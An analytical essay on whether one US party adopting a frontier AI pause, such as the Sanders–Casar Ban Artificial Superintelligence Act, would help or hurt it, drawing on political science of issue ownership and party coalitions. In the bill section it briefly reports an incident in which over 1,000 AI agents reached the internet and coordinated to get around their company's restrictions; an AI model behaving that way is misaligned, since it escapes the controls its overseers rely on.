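# Would partisan polarization of AI risk help or hurt demands for a pause?

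## The demand for a pause and the two arguments about giving it a party

A pause on frontier AI is a binding halt to the development of the most advanced AI systems until developers and regulators meet stated safety conditions. People who call for one fear that companies are building, or will soon build, machines that nobody can control. The demand became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asked AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The large laboratories continued training, and the demand has since grown from a request to companies into a bill before the US Congress.

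That change brought in party politics. Campaigners for a pause disagree about whether one of the two American parties should adopt their cause. Some expect a party's support to bring money, votes and a place on Congress's agenda. Others would rather keep the pause out of both parties' programs because they fear a repeat of climate change, on which the parties split and most legislation stalled.

As of December 2026, Donald Trump, who opposes slowing AI down, has two years left as president, and his party has just lost the midterm elections. The progressive news site Common Dreams called the loss a landslide in *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). On 30 November, the heads of two leading AI companies asked for limits on the pace of AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself, as Phillips reported in *Call Me A Radical* (2026).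 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act contains the demand for a pause. It was written by Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), Sanders introduced the Senate version (S. 5493) that day, Casar introduced the House version (H.R. 10538) the next day, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, was among the original sponsors.

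In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders argued against relying on AI companies' own promises of caution. It said that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if their technology outran their safeguards, but that none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. The office also pointed to an incident in July, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, in which more than 1,000 of the company's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) found a way onto the internet and coordinated to get around its restrictions.

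The bill contains a temporary halt and a permanent prohibition, which cover different things. The halt applies to "advanced" AI, which the House version generally defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more arithmetic operations, a threshold the new department's secretary would adjust each year. The Standard reported that during the halt nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above the threshold, or deploy one that was not yet on the market. Systems already on sale could presumably stay in use unmodified. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI.

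The halt lasts until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has issued the required safety rules. Its length therefore depends heavily on who is president when the law takes effect. A president who disliked the halt could fill the posts quickly and approve weak rules, while one who never filled them would leave the halt in force, at least legally.

The permanent prohibition applies to superintelligence, which the sponsors redefined within weeks. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Under the release of 23 September, preserved in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system must exceed human performance across most domains or be capable of destroying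 or disempowering humanity. The narrower wording helps the sponsors, because under "match or exceed" an opponent could have argued that the bill outlawed a product customers were already using. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day the sponsors announced the bill, and Brockman said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI on a level with people, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

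The bill regains some of that breadth by also banning systems with what it terms superintelligence precursor characteristics. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. The ban's scope would depend heavily on how the department interpreted the word "deceive".

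After the halt ended, a company would have to submit its plans to the department before developing an advanced system and obtain final approval before releasing it. This is effectively a licensing scheme, and Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. The sponsors also promise a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which usually means forced dissolution. The United States would seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement.

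The companies' proposals of 30 November are modest by comparison. According to Phillips's more specific account, Anthropic would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors. Common Dreams reported that Amodei was halting development of Anthropic's most advanced models, but postponing a training run by six weeks does not halt development. Anthropic's decision also doesn't bind its competitors, which Altman and Brockman conceded when they asked for shared standards so that progress would not put more cautious developers at a disadvantage.

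The reports by Roll Call, The Standard and the Associated Press (*‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026) name Sanders, Casar and Ansari as sponsors, but no Republicans. The support that the sponsors advertised came from current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The Associated Press reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and it has been in committee since September. Bills lapse when a Congress ends. Around the time of his Senate speech of 2 December, in which he called AI a "national emergency", Sanders planned to reintroduce the bill in the session that opens in January 2027. It will then need a new list of sponsors, and a Republican among them would be the first sign of broader support.

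### What it would mean for AI risk to be polarized

People who warn that AI risk is "becoming political" may mean any of four developments, each of which can happen without the others.

Salience is how much an issue matters to voters when they choose, as distinct from which side they take. The two are easy to confuse in the figures Sanders cited in his speech. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* reports him saying that 70 percent of Americans oppose AI data centers in their communities and that 81 percent think Congress is doing too little to regulate AI. Neither figure measures how much the issue affects people's votes. A voter can tell a pollster they want stricter rules for AI and then vote on the price of groceries. The local ballots Sanders cited are stronger evidence of salience. According to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national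 emergency'*, he said that voters in 46 of 47 communities had chosen to restrict or suspend the building of data centers. Those voters acted on their opinion, but a vote on a nearby data center is weak evidence of how much they care about halting training runs.

A split among leaders is a difference in what politicians say and how they vote, and one exists on AI. Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September, "We will only encourage superintelligence." The next day, Sanders and Casar unveiled a bill to ban it. But the split does not neatly follow party lines. The Associated Press counted Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk among those at odds with the president over government oversight, and Sanders has shared a conference program with Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser.

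A split among voters develops more slowly and is harder to reverse. It happens largely through sorting, in which people's opinions on an issue come to match their party's. Sorting results in large part from cue-taking, in which voters with no firm view adopt the position of leaders they trust. Leaders may disagree over an issue for years before their voters divide. The Associated Press found in September that the AI debate had scrambled alliances among voters as well as in Washington, which is roughly the opposite of sorting.

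Issue ownership is a lasting public belief that one party handles an issue better and cares about it more. It does not require disagreement about the goal. Nearly everyone wants less crime, for example, but the public has long trusted Republicans more on the issue. A party can therefore own an issue that has never been polarized in the usual sense of the two parties' leaders, voters or both moving to opposite positions.

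A cause has a partisan home when one party lasting adopts it as part of its program. Unlike ownership, which depends on what voters think, a home is built by a party's politicians as they write platforms, choose candidates and devote floor time to the cause. The pause has a bill and a faction behind it, but no home yet. Other Democrats who may run in 2028 have moved toward regulating AI but not toward a halt. In September, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies.

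### How many votes a pause needs

Whether a home would be worth having depends partly on arithmetic. The numbers below assume that every member votes and no seat is vacant.

| Step | House (435 members) | Senate (100 members) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill | 218 | 51, or 50 and the vice president |
| Bring most bills to a final vote despite a filibuster | no equivalent | 60 |
| Pass tax and spending measures by reconciliation | 218 | 51, or 50 and the vice president |
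| Override a president's veto | 290 | 67 |
| Consent to a treaty | no role | 67 |

Under the Senate filibuster, most bills need 60 votes to reach a final vote. Reconciliation is a budget procedure that avoids this requirement for taxes and spending. A bill that creates a department, bans a kind of research and punishes violations with prison does not qualify for reconciliation, so it needs 60 votes.

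While Trump is president the figures to watch are 290 and 67. Neither party has held that many seats in both chambers since the 1960s. Unless he changes his mind, then, no majority that Democrats could realistically win on their own would enact a pause before January 2029. Anyone who expects dangerous systems before that date has to care about Republican votes, however good the long-run case for a Democratic home may be. (A Republican home would change the sum, since the president leads that party.)

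### The case for a party home

Written out in full, the argument that campaigners should welcome a party runs like this.

1. A major party makes the pause a lasting part of its program.
2. Its donors, activists and candidates work for the pause, its loyal voters come round to it, and its leaders in Congress give it hearings and floor time.
3. The party wins the presidency and both chambers of Congress.
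4. It spends its majority on the pause ahead of other things it wants.
5. The pause becomes law.

The bluntest signed statement of this view is a post on X by Ansari, who wrote that a pause on advanced AI, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence had to be at the top of the "Democratic agenda on day 1". Sanders and Casar had taken much the same line in September, when they wanted their bill to ban superintelligence to be a top priority if Democrats retook the House and Senate, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Progressives in Congress also hoped that Democratic presidential candidates would take it up, Wu reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (2026). Sanders said, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now."

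These demands are addressed to a party, but they don't explain why one party would serve the pause better than an alliance across both. Sanders came closest to giving a reason when he told reporters that AI companies were putting tens of millions of dollars into the midterms, and that supporters of restraint would have to "rally the American people" to overcome the campaign finance system that let them do so. His point suggests an argument for working through a party, since a campaign that cannot match an industry's spending needs large numbers of voters and volunteers, and a party already has them. Sanders did not make that argument explicitly, and he leads the effort as an independent.

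The argument is weakest when a winning party has to choose which promises to act on. New majorities have more promises than floor time, and the plans from Moore and Newsom show how a politician can adopt the worry about AI without supporting a pause. If Democrats took up AI safety and settled on testing requirements, the pause would have a party's attention but would no longer be the demand that the party was being asked to meet.

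### The case against one

The opposing argument starts from the same event.

1. A major party makes the pause a lasting part of its program.
2. Leaders of the other party come out against it, since defeating it has become a way of defeating their opponents.
3. Voters who had no settled view follow their leaders, and opinion sorts by party.
4. Legislators in the second party who might have voted for a pause now fear their own primary voters.
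5. The bill never reaches 60 votes, or it passes with one party's votes and the other party repeals it on returning to power.

Opponents can block a bill without all five. Forty-one senators can sustain a filibuster whatever their voters think, so a split among leaders is enough. Sorting keeps the opposition in place after the leaders who began it have gone.

Trump's position is weak evidence that Republican leaders would oppose a pause because Democrats had adopted it. He spoke against limits at the United Nations less than three weeks after Sanders and Casar announced their bill, but the reasons he gave were a race with China and his dislike of a "globalist scheme" of control. Nothing he said there suggests that he was responding to their bill. If he would have opposed a pause anyway, Democrats lose less by adopting it than the argument supposes. But the president's opinion is not yet his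 party's, and Casar has begun to tie the two together. His statement on the bill contrasted experts' warnings of mass death with the remark that "Donald Trump says he wants to encourage it". Republican voters who hear the case in that form learn that the bill is on the other side before they hear what it contains.

Among AI safety organizations, the Alliance for Secure AI is an example of the more cautious strategy. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse the ban in their bill, saying that "a more measured approach" was necessary. Three weeks earlier, he had urged Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in a *Washington Examiner* op-ed to reach an enforceable deal. He objected to the bill's scope, not its party, so at most his conduct suggests that he accepts the argument against tying a pause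 to one party. Still, an organization that hopes to persuade a Republican president has an obvious reason not to endorse a progressive bill. Sanders partly follows the same strategy, since he also urged Trump to work with Xi on limits.

The two arguments can both be right about what a party does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Democrats hold 53 Senate seats, and that a pause neither party has claimed would get 49 votes, 34 from Democrats and 15 from Republicans. If the Democrats then adopted it, and 51 of their senators supported it but only one Republican still did, it would get 52 votes. Under a simple majority, the Democrats' adoption would turn a narrow defeat into a win. Under the 60-vote rule both versions fail, and the partisan one has almost no room to grow, because even a unanimous Democratic caucus would bring it only to 54. The unclaimed version needs 11 more votes and has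 51 senators left to persuade. Which situation is better depends on the size of the two shifts, the voting threshold, and whether anybody could win those 11 votes.

Some people in the AI safety debate think that campaigners do not really have this choice. On their view, any issue that becomes salient enough will divide the parties, whoever sponsors the first bill, so it is best to pass what one can while few voters are watching. That approach suits measures that few people would campaign for or against, such as reporting duties or a testing office, but hardly a halt to an industry's main line of work, which the companies would notice at once. Congress also struggled to agree on much milder rules before the autumn of 2026, even though the public was paying far less attention to the subject then. The issue is now salient. Trump has put superintelligence before the General Assembly, governors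 with presidential hopes are publishing AI plans, and Sanders wants every Democratic candidate to talk about it. People who hoped to legislate before this happened now have to work out what can still pass.

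## What a party gives a cause and what it takes in return

People who want a party to adopt the pause assume that the party would bring it voters, donors and candidates, and would later use a majority to enact it. Political scientists have studied both assumptions, mostly on older issues such as taxes, health care and abortion. They find that parties do legislate for the causes they adopt, but that this can take decades and that the people who brought the cause to the party rarely set the terms alone.

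### How a party comes to own an issue

The usual starting point is Petrocik's *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study* (1996). In his account, a party works on a problem for years, proposing remedies and passing laws, until voters believe its politicians are more committed than the other side's to doing something about it. Its candidates then campaign on that problem so that voters will have it in mind when they choose. If this works, people who worry about the problem vote for the party with the better reputation on it. Voters can switch parties this way without changing their opinions. For example, someone who trusts Republicans on crime and Democrats on health care may switch because crime has replaced health care in the news.

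Petrocik tested the theory on the presidential elections from 1960 to 1992, using news reports to see what candidates emphasized and surveys in which voters named the problems that mattered most. Candidates did emphasize different problems, and voters' concerns helped predict their votes even after he controlled for the standard predictors. But the preference may have come first, because voters who already like a candidate may pick up that candidate's concerns.

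*Partisanship now trumps political parties' ownership of issues among voters* (Wright, Clifford and Simas, 2022) reports an experiment in which 1,009 American adults read three sets of three headlines in September 2019. Two headlines in each set covered issues that one party owns, such as terrorism for the Republicans or health care for the Democrats. Each participant saw only one party's issues, chosen at random. Participants then chose between Donald Trump and each of four possible Democratic opponents, and between the parties' candidates for the House. Reading about Republican issues meaningfully raised Republican support only among the 161 pure independents, who lean toward neither party, and apparently only among those of them who knew the parties' reputations.

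Those independents made up 16 percent of the sample. Nine headlines are a poor substitute for a campaign, and most people in 2019 had already made up their minds about Trump, so the effect might be larger in another race. A few independents can also decide a close election. Even so, a party strategist would have little reason to expect many votes from making AI risk the party's issue, and so little reason to give up much for it.

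A party that wanted to make AI risk its issue could probably still compete for it. *Issue Ownership and Representation* (Egan 2006) used a 2002 poll that asked which party people trusted to handle various problems. Independents preferred the Democrats on the environment by 70 percent to 30, and the Republicans on terrorism by the same margin. On corporate financial fraud, then a new scandal, they preferred the Democrats by 56 to 44, a gap Egan considered small. AI is also a new issue, and pollsters have begun to ask which party people trust on it.

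A party can also gain by campaigning on a rival's issue. The Monkey Cage (2009), a political science blog, discussed research by Walgrave and colleagues in which parties gained this way, especially if they received heavy media coverage, which a president can easily get. Gaining a lasting advantage on the issue is harder. In 2003 the Republicans added prescription drugs to Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, but the Democrats' lead on health care barely changed. If the Democrats had already built a better reputation on AI, they might likewise keep it after a Republican deal with China.

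### What owners deliver

When people say that a party handles an issue better, they may mean that they like its policies, that it gets results, or that it tries harder. In *Partisan Priorities* (2013), Egan tried to find out which. He used thousands of survey questions, asked in national polls over forty years, about which party would do a better job on an issue. He estimated each party's lead on each issue by decade and found that the parties mostly still led on the same issues as in the 1970s.

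He rejected the first two explanations. In his 2006 paper, he had thought that the public tended to share the owning party's positions, but the evidence in the book contradicted this. Over several decades, the typical voter was more likely to agree with the Democrats on foreign policy, even though people generally trusted Republicans on that issue. National conditions also did not detectably improve when the party that owned an issue held power. But each party did put more effort into its own issues. Democrats and Republicans, from leaders to ordinary supporters, ranked their own party's issues as more important, and each party in office passed more major laws and spent more federal money on them.

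This supports part of the case for a party home, since parties do legislate on the issues they own. But Egan also found that a party's lawmakers respond less to shifts in public opinion on those issues, because the party's activists are especially rigid about them. On taxes, for example, the public wanted cuts in general and Republicans were devoted to making them, but the party's activists decided whose taxes would fall. In a 2012 CNN survey, 72 percent of adults wanted people who made at least $1 million a year to pay at least 30 percent of it in taxes. The budget that House Republicans passed that spring would have cut the top income tax rate from 35 percent to 25. All but 6 of the 242 House Republicans had signed a pledge by the lobbying group Americans for Tax Reform to oppose any increase in income tax rates.

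Campaigners for a pause want a policy that would survive a popular new product or a year without alarming news, and a party that ignores swings in opinion could supply one. But that depends on the party listening to them rather than to other activists. If the Democratic Party listened instead to unions that fear for jobs, or residents who oppose data centers, its lawmakers could be just as stubborn about AI without caring about a pause.

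The theory is also hard to apply to a halt. Egan limits ownership to consensus issues, where nearly everyone shares the goal and people argue about means and priorities. A party improves its reputation by pursuing clean air or safe streets, but it cannot do this as easily on abortion or guns, where people disagree about the goal itself. Preventing an AI disaster is presumably a consensus goal, and a halt is one disputed way to pursue it. Democrats could therefore earn the reputation with a testing law alone.

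### How a movement becomes part of a party

Karol (2009), in *Party Position Change in American Politics*, treats a party as a coalition, managed by politicians, of groups that care intensely about particular issues. Politicians change the party's position when a group in the coalition changes its mind, when they want to recruit a new group, or when they experiment on an issue that no group in the coalition has claimed. Karol uses abortion and gun control as the examples of recruitment in the chapter *Coalition Group Incorporation*. Politicians have more freedom on unclaimed issues, and their positions there are less stable.

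The pause currently looks like an unclaimed issue. The supporters Sanders and Casar advertised were individual employees of AI companies, who can lend a bill credibility but cannot deliver a bloc of votes. A Democrat can therefore take up the cause or drop it with little political risk. But Karol found that sitting politicians who change their own positions account for far more party change than scholars had recognized. Campaigners would therefore need to give Democrats who now prefer milder regulation a reason to support a pause, but would not have to replace them all.

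In *When Movements Anchor Parties* (2015), Daniel Schlozman, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, calls a movement an anchor when it becomes a central part of a party's coalition and shapes the party's position on the issues the movement cares about most. His successful cases are organized labor, which joined the Democrats in the 1930s, and the Christian Right, which joined the Republicans after the 1970s. He told Engler and Engler, in *How to Take Over a Political Party*, that such movements offer a party votes, either from their own supporters or from people they can reach through their networks and money. In return, the party advances their agenda and doesn't drop them once they are out of the news.

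Unions are an example of this exchange. The Service Employees International Union, for which health care was a leading issue, spent more than $16 million to support Barack Obama in 2008, according to Egan, and Obama signed the Affordable Care Act in 2010. That spending alone did not produce the law. Labor had been part of the coalition behind it for generations and had helped create Medicare in the 1960s.

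Scholars disagree about whether interest groups or politicians lead parties. *A Theory of Political Parties* (Bawn, Cohen and colleagues, 2012) treats interest groups and activists as the key actors, who agree on a common agenda and screen candidates for nomination. In an older view, which Protect Democracy's *How Did We Get Here* associates with the economist Anthony Downs, ambitious politicians are in charge and promise policies to groups to win elections. If Bawn and colleagues are right, a small, well-organized pause movement could gain a lot by concentrating on a few Democratic primaries. If Downs was right, the movement would have to show that it could sway votes in the general election.

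The Populist farmers' movement of the 1890s and the movement against the Vietnam War are among those that failed to become anchors. The antiwar movement is the more useful warning here. Its veterans held senior positions in the Democratic Party for decades, but Schlozman told Engler and Engler that they brought no organized movement with them and that many became the liberal hawks of the 1990s. A pause movement made up mostly of researchers and policy specialists could end the same way, with sympathizers in good jobs but no members whom senators have to fear.

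A party may also refuse a movement because its demand would drive away one of the party's existing partners. Labor's demands cost employers money, but they did not require an industry to stop its main work. Democrats who depend on donors or workers in the technology industry would have to weigh losing them against whatever a pause movement brought. Schlozman gives much of the credit for successful alliances to brokers, people with ties to both sides who find policies and candidates that each can accept. Casar could do this on the party's side. The movement would need a counterpart who could agree to an amendment on its behalf and persuade its supporters to accept it.

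Some movements have won a great deal without anchoring a party. Schlozman cites the campaign for gay rights, which changed the culture first, and concedes that he might have advised it badly. He recommends working with both parties, as the pharmaceutical industry does, for people who want "to affect some sliver of policy", and anchoring for those who want to change the balance of power in American politics. A pause fits both descriptions. It is a single rule about a single technology, which suggests working with both parties, but it would also take a decision worth enormous sums away from some of the country's richest companies. Campaigners could therefore draw opposite conclusions from Schlozman, depending on whether they see a pause as a technical safety measure or a fight with corporate power.

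### The price of the alliance

Movements that anchor a party give things up for that position. In the late 1940s, as the Cold War intensified, the labor movement expelled its Communist-led unions, which contained many of its most dedicated organizers. The Christian Right had to accept second place to economic conservatives in Ronald Reagan's party. Both movements also lost some freedom to say what they wanted, because they had to protect their allies. Schlozman thinks the sacrifices were worth it, since change in the United States is hard and no small group will be a majority.

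A pause movement would have more trouble than labor did making the concessions a party wants in return. Labor could accept half of a wage increase and come back for the rest. A halt is much harder to divide, because exempting one leading company would let the most dangerous work continue. The movement could give up the prison terms in the Sanders–Casar bill or accept a higher computing threshold, but a party that wanted a larger concession would probably ask it to give up the halt itself.

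The sociologists Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward draw a different lesson from the history of protest. Commons Library's *Should we disrupt the Democratic Party or try to take it over?* summarizes their view that movements win by raising conflicts that politicize voters and force politicians to respond. Schlozman replied, in his interview with Engler and Engler, that such moments are rare and that protest fades. The National Welfare Rights Organization, an impressive campaign by welfare recipients, quickly fell apart once it began to weaken. His reply is weaker for people who expect dangerous AI within a few years, since they might need only one such moment to pass a law. But someone would still have to defend the law afterward, possibly for a long time if the halt had no fixed end.

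### What happened to the antiwar movement

Protest can also fade because the allied party wins. The best-known evidence concerns the movement against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which Heaney and Rojas studied in *Party in the Street* (2015). For an earlier article, *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (2011), they surveyed 5,398 demonstrators at antiwar protests between January 2007, just after the Democrats had won Congress, and December 2009, nearly a year into Obama's presidency. They also interviewed the movement's leaders and observed its events.

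Antiwar rallies drew tens of thousands of people at the start of that period, but Heaney and Rojas counted only 107 at one in Chicago in October 2009. Self-identified Democrats had withdrawn disproportionately, which left the movement smaller and more radical. Yet the wars continued, and Obama sent more troops to Afghanistan that year. Heaney and Rojas concluded that many Democrats had protested largely out of hostility to the Republicans, and lost this motive once their own party won elections.

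Violence in Iraq also fell in those years, the financial crisis gave people more urgent worries, and Democrats had some reason to trust Obama to end a war he had opposed from the beginning. The surveys covered only people who came to each protest, so they could not show why a particular person had stopped coming. But a calmer Iraq should have led independents to stop protesting too, and the disproportionate loss of Democrats is hard to explain without party loyalty.

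Because Trump favors superintelligence, protests against it are likely to attract people who oppose him for many other reasons. Those people make the movement look larger while he is in office. If a Democrat took over in January 2029, they might stop protesting just when there was a president willing to sign a pause bill. Organizers could estimate this risk in advance by asking people at their events which party they support and why they came, as Heaney and Rojas did. If most people say they came because of Trump, organizers should expect the movement to shrink after 2028.

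### When a group has nowhere else to go

Paul Frymer describes a related danger in *Uneasy Alliances* (1999), a study of Black Americans and the two parties. He calls a group "captured" when it votes overwhelmingly for one party and the other party makes no serious effort to win its support. The group's leaders then cannot credibly threaten to leave. Their own party has a strong incentive to keep the group's demands off the agenda, because it thinks they would alienate the swing voters it is competing for. The party still appeals for the group's votes at election time because it needs turnout.

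Capture has limits, however. In an interview published by the Niskanen Center, a researcher described how often the views of different racial groups match what the government does. Racial and ethnic minorities lost on policy much more than white Americans did when Republicans held the presidency or the Senate, while Black Americans had some advantage when Democrats held them. A group can be worse off than it would be if both parties wanted its votes, and still do better when its own party wins. (These figures cover policy in general, so they cannot show what happened to the demands that mattered most to Black voters.)

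Advocates of a pause do not yet meet Frymer's conditions, because no identifiable bloc of pause voters belongs to one party. Such a bloc could form if the Democrats adopted the demand and Republican supporters then dropped away. The remaining supporters would mostly vote for Democrats anyway, and they could hardly threaten to defect while a Republican president favored superintelligence. If Democratic leaders thought a pause would drive away swing voters, they could set the demand aside and still expect to keep its supporters' votes.

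Pause supporters would also be in a weaker position than Black voters, Frymer's main example. Democrats cannot win nationally without strong support from Black voters, so even a party that neglects them has to think about their turnout. Nobody has shown that there are enough pause supporters for a party to lose the presidency if they stayed home. Their remaining threats are to withhold money and volunteers or to back primary challengers. They could also keep some Republicans interested in the cause, which would preserve the option of turning to the other party that captured groups lack.

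### From a campaign promise to a law

Tax cuts and health care, the two issues that open Egan's book, show how widely the time between a party's promise and a law can vary. In 1977, two Republicans, Representative Jack Kemp and Senator William Roth, introduced a bill to cut tax rates by about 30 percent. It had little chance of passing then, but four years later, after Republicans had won the presidency and the Senate, it became the centerpiece of Reagan's tax cuts. Democrats had wanted since Harry Truman's presidency in the 1940s to extend health coverage to nearly everyone, but they didn't pass a law to do so until 2010.

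Agreement within the coalition explains some of the difference. In 1981, Republican legislators already backed a specific proposal. On health care, unions helped kill a national insurance plan in the mid-1970s because it did not go far enough, even though Senator Edward Kennedy, the cause's great champion, was a sponsor. Similar complaints divided liberals over Bill Clinton's plan in the 1990s. Democrats who want a pause have a bill, but the party's governors are working on milder plans. If the disagreement lasts until 2029, a new majority could spend its first months arguing and then turn to something easier.

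The anti-tax movement could also punish politicians who broke the promise. Senator Richard Lugar of Indiana was one of the few Republicans who had not signed the tax pledge. In 2012, the Club for Growth, an anti-tax group, spent an estimated $1.7 million against him, and he lost his primary after six terms. Other Republicans could see the risk of not signing. Anti-tax groups were still targeting their own party's lawmakers after decades of success on taxes, the opposite of what happened to the antiwar movement once its allies were in power.

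A party that agrees on a policy and disciplines its members can still lack the votes to pass it. Reagan needed Democratic support to cut taxes in 1981 because Democrats controlled the House, and he got it partly because lower taxes were also popular with Democratic voters. To get a pause past a filibuster, Democrats would have to discipline their own members without making the cause too politically risky for the Republicans whose votes they would also need.

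The 2028 primaries should start to show whether the party means to legislate. Many candidates may talk about AI, since talk commits them to little. If a senator who had favored testing rules but opposed a halt came to support one for fear of a primary challenger, that would be better evidence that the demand for a pause had gained some power in the party.

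## Which American party would claim AI risk

Trump's opposition to slowing AI down makes the Democrats the obvious party to adopt the cause, and several of their possible 2028 candidates now talk about AI far more than they did at the start of the year. But some well-known Republicans also want restraint, and voters trust the two parties about equally on AI. A new issue can also divide the parties on one bill and unite them on the next, depending on what the sponsors ask for and who supports them, as happened with the first state laws on AI.

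### What divided the parties on early AI laws

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied state lawmaking from 2019 to 2022, before either party had a settled position on AI. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered. They also followed AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado through hearings and votes. They looked for what they call partisan triggers: how sponsors define the problem, which policy tools they choose, which policy area they place the issue in, and which stakeholders take part.

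The clearest example of how the definition of the problem can matter is Idaho's 2019 law on software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, first proposed requiring proof that such software was free of bias. One opponent denied that the bias existed, and another said that cash bail was the greater injustice. Chaney then dropped the requirement, argued mainly that the public should be able to see how the software worked, and won a unanimous vote in the Republican-dominated legislature. In the survey, too, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties divided when a bill connected those risks to racial discrimination, about which they already disagreed. They have no such history of disagreement about machines escaping human control, so a Republican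 should find it easier to worry about that in public.

Legislators in both parties agreed about a danger but not about the remedy. Formal government regulation was chosen by 67 percent of the Democratic legislators but only 38 percent of the Republicans, and most Republicans preferred softer oversight. In 2019, Illinois lawmakers from both parties voted to make employers tell job applicants when AI would review their video interviews and get their consent. Two years later, a small bloc of Republicans opposed an amendment that made some employers report applicants' race and ethnicity, even though it had no means of enforcement. Many Republicans could share Sanders and Casar's fears and still reject their bill because it would create a new federal department and impose prison terms.

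In 2021, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed a Colorado bill on AI in insurance pricing or asked for radical changes to it, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. It passed on a party-line vote. A year later, the legislature considered a bill to pause police and public school purchases of facial recognition software. Six academics supported it, only two witnesses opposed it, and some Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for it. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that the academics may have made a difference. But the facial recognition bill also restricted business less than the insurance bill had, because it applied mainly to public agencies.

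Business can also push Republicans toward regulation. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, helped draft the Idaho law because the software threatened its members' business. Republican legislators ranked companies much higher than Democratic legislators did among the groups they should listen to, so an industry that expected to lose from AI might persuade them where a civil rights group could not. The heads of AI companies who have asked for a slower pace are less useful allies because, as Basu reported in *Washington's AI paralysis* (2026), Trump's supporters in venture capital regard their alarm as a ploy to lock in favorable rules.

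How far the parties divide over AI depends on the area of policy, because they bring their old positions with them. Among the state legislators, 51 percent of Democrats but 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits. On personalized recommendations, such as those on social media, the figures were 53 and 48 percent. Sponsors sometimes look for an area where a bill will meet less resistance, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping." Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, which kept it from becoming another argument about crime. Supporters of a pause have a similar choice. Sanders and Casar have made it part of a fight against corporate power, which suits Democrats, but it could also be presented as a matter of arms control and national security, where voters have tended to trust Republicans.

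The study explains how a bill divides legislators better than it predicts what they would do now. About 2 percent of the legislators responded, the Democratic percentages come from roughly 43 people, and the survey predates ChatGPT. Jacobson and colleagues followed only bills that became law, so they could not observe a partisan fight that killed one. They also believe the opportunity for cooperation has narrowed since 2022, as AI developers have coordinated their lobbying and legislators have moved from disclosure rules to tougher ones.

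### Why the Democrats are closest

Trump has left Democrats plenty of room to claim AI risk as their issue. He told the United Nations that he would only encourage superintelligence, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that he has called warnings about AI a "hoax". After meeting technology executives at the White House, he said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium in September. He argued, as Trump's former AI czar David Sacks had, that companies worried about the pace could slow themselves down. Only 8 percent of the Republicans in the state survey had favored industry self-regulation. Opinion in the party may have changed in the five years since, but Trump and Johnson may also disagree with Republican officeholders more than they appear to.

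Democratic leaders took longer to treat AI as urgent. In December 2025, when Republicans were trying to stop states from regulating AI, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries avoided taking a side, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). By the following September he was calling his caucus together to debate what to do, and Barack Obama was privately urging the party to make AI a top priority, Basu reported. Democrats still disagreed about the remedy. Sanders and Casar wanted a ban, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked for a bipartisan select committee with subpoena power, and Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland demanded that OpenAI open its models to federal safety reviews.

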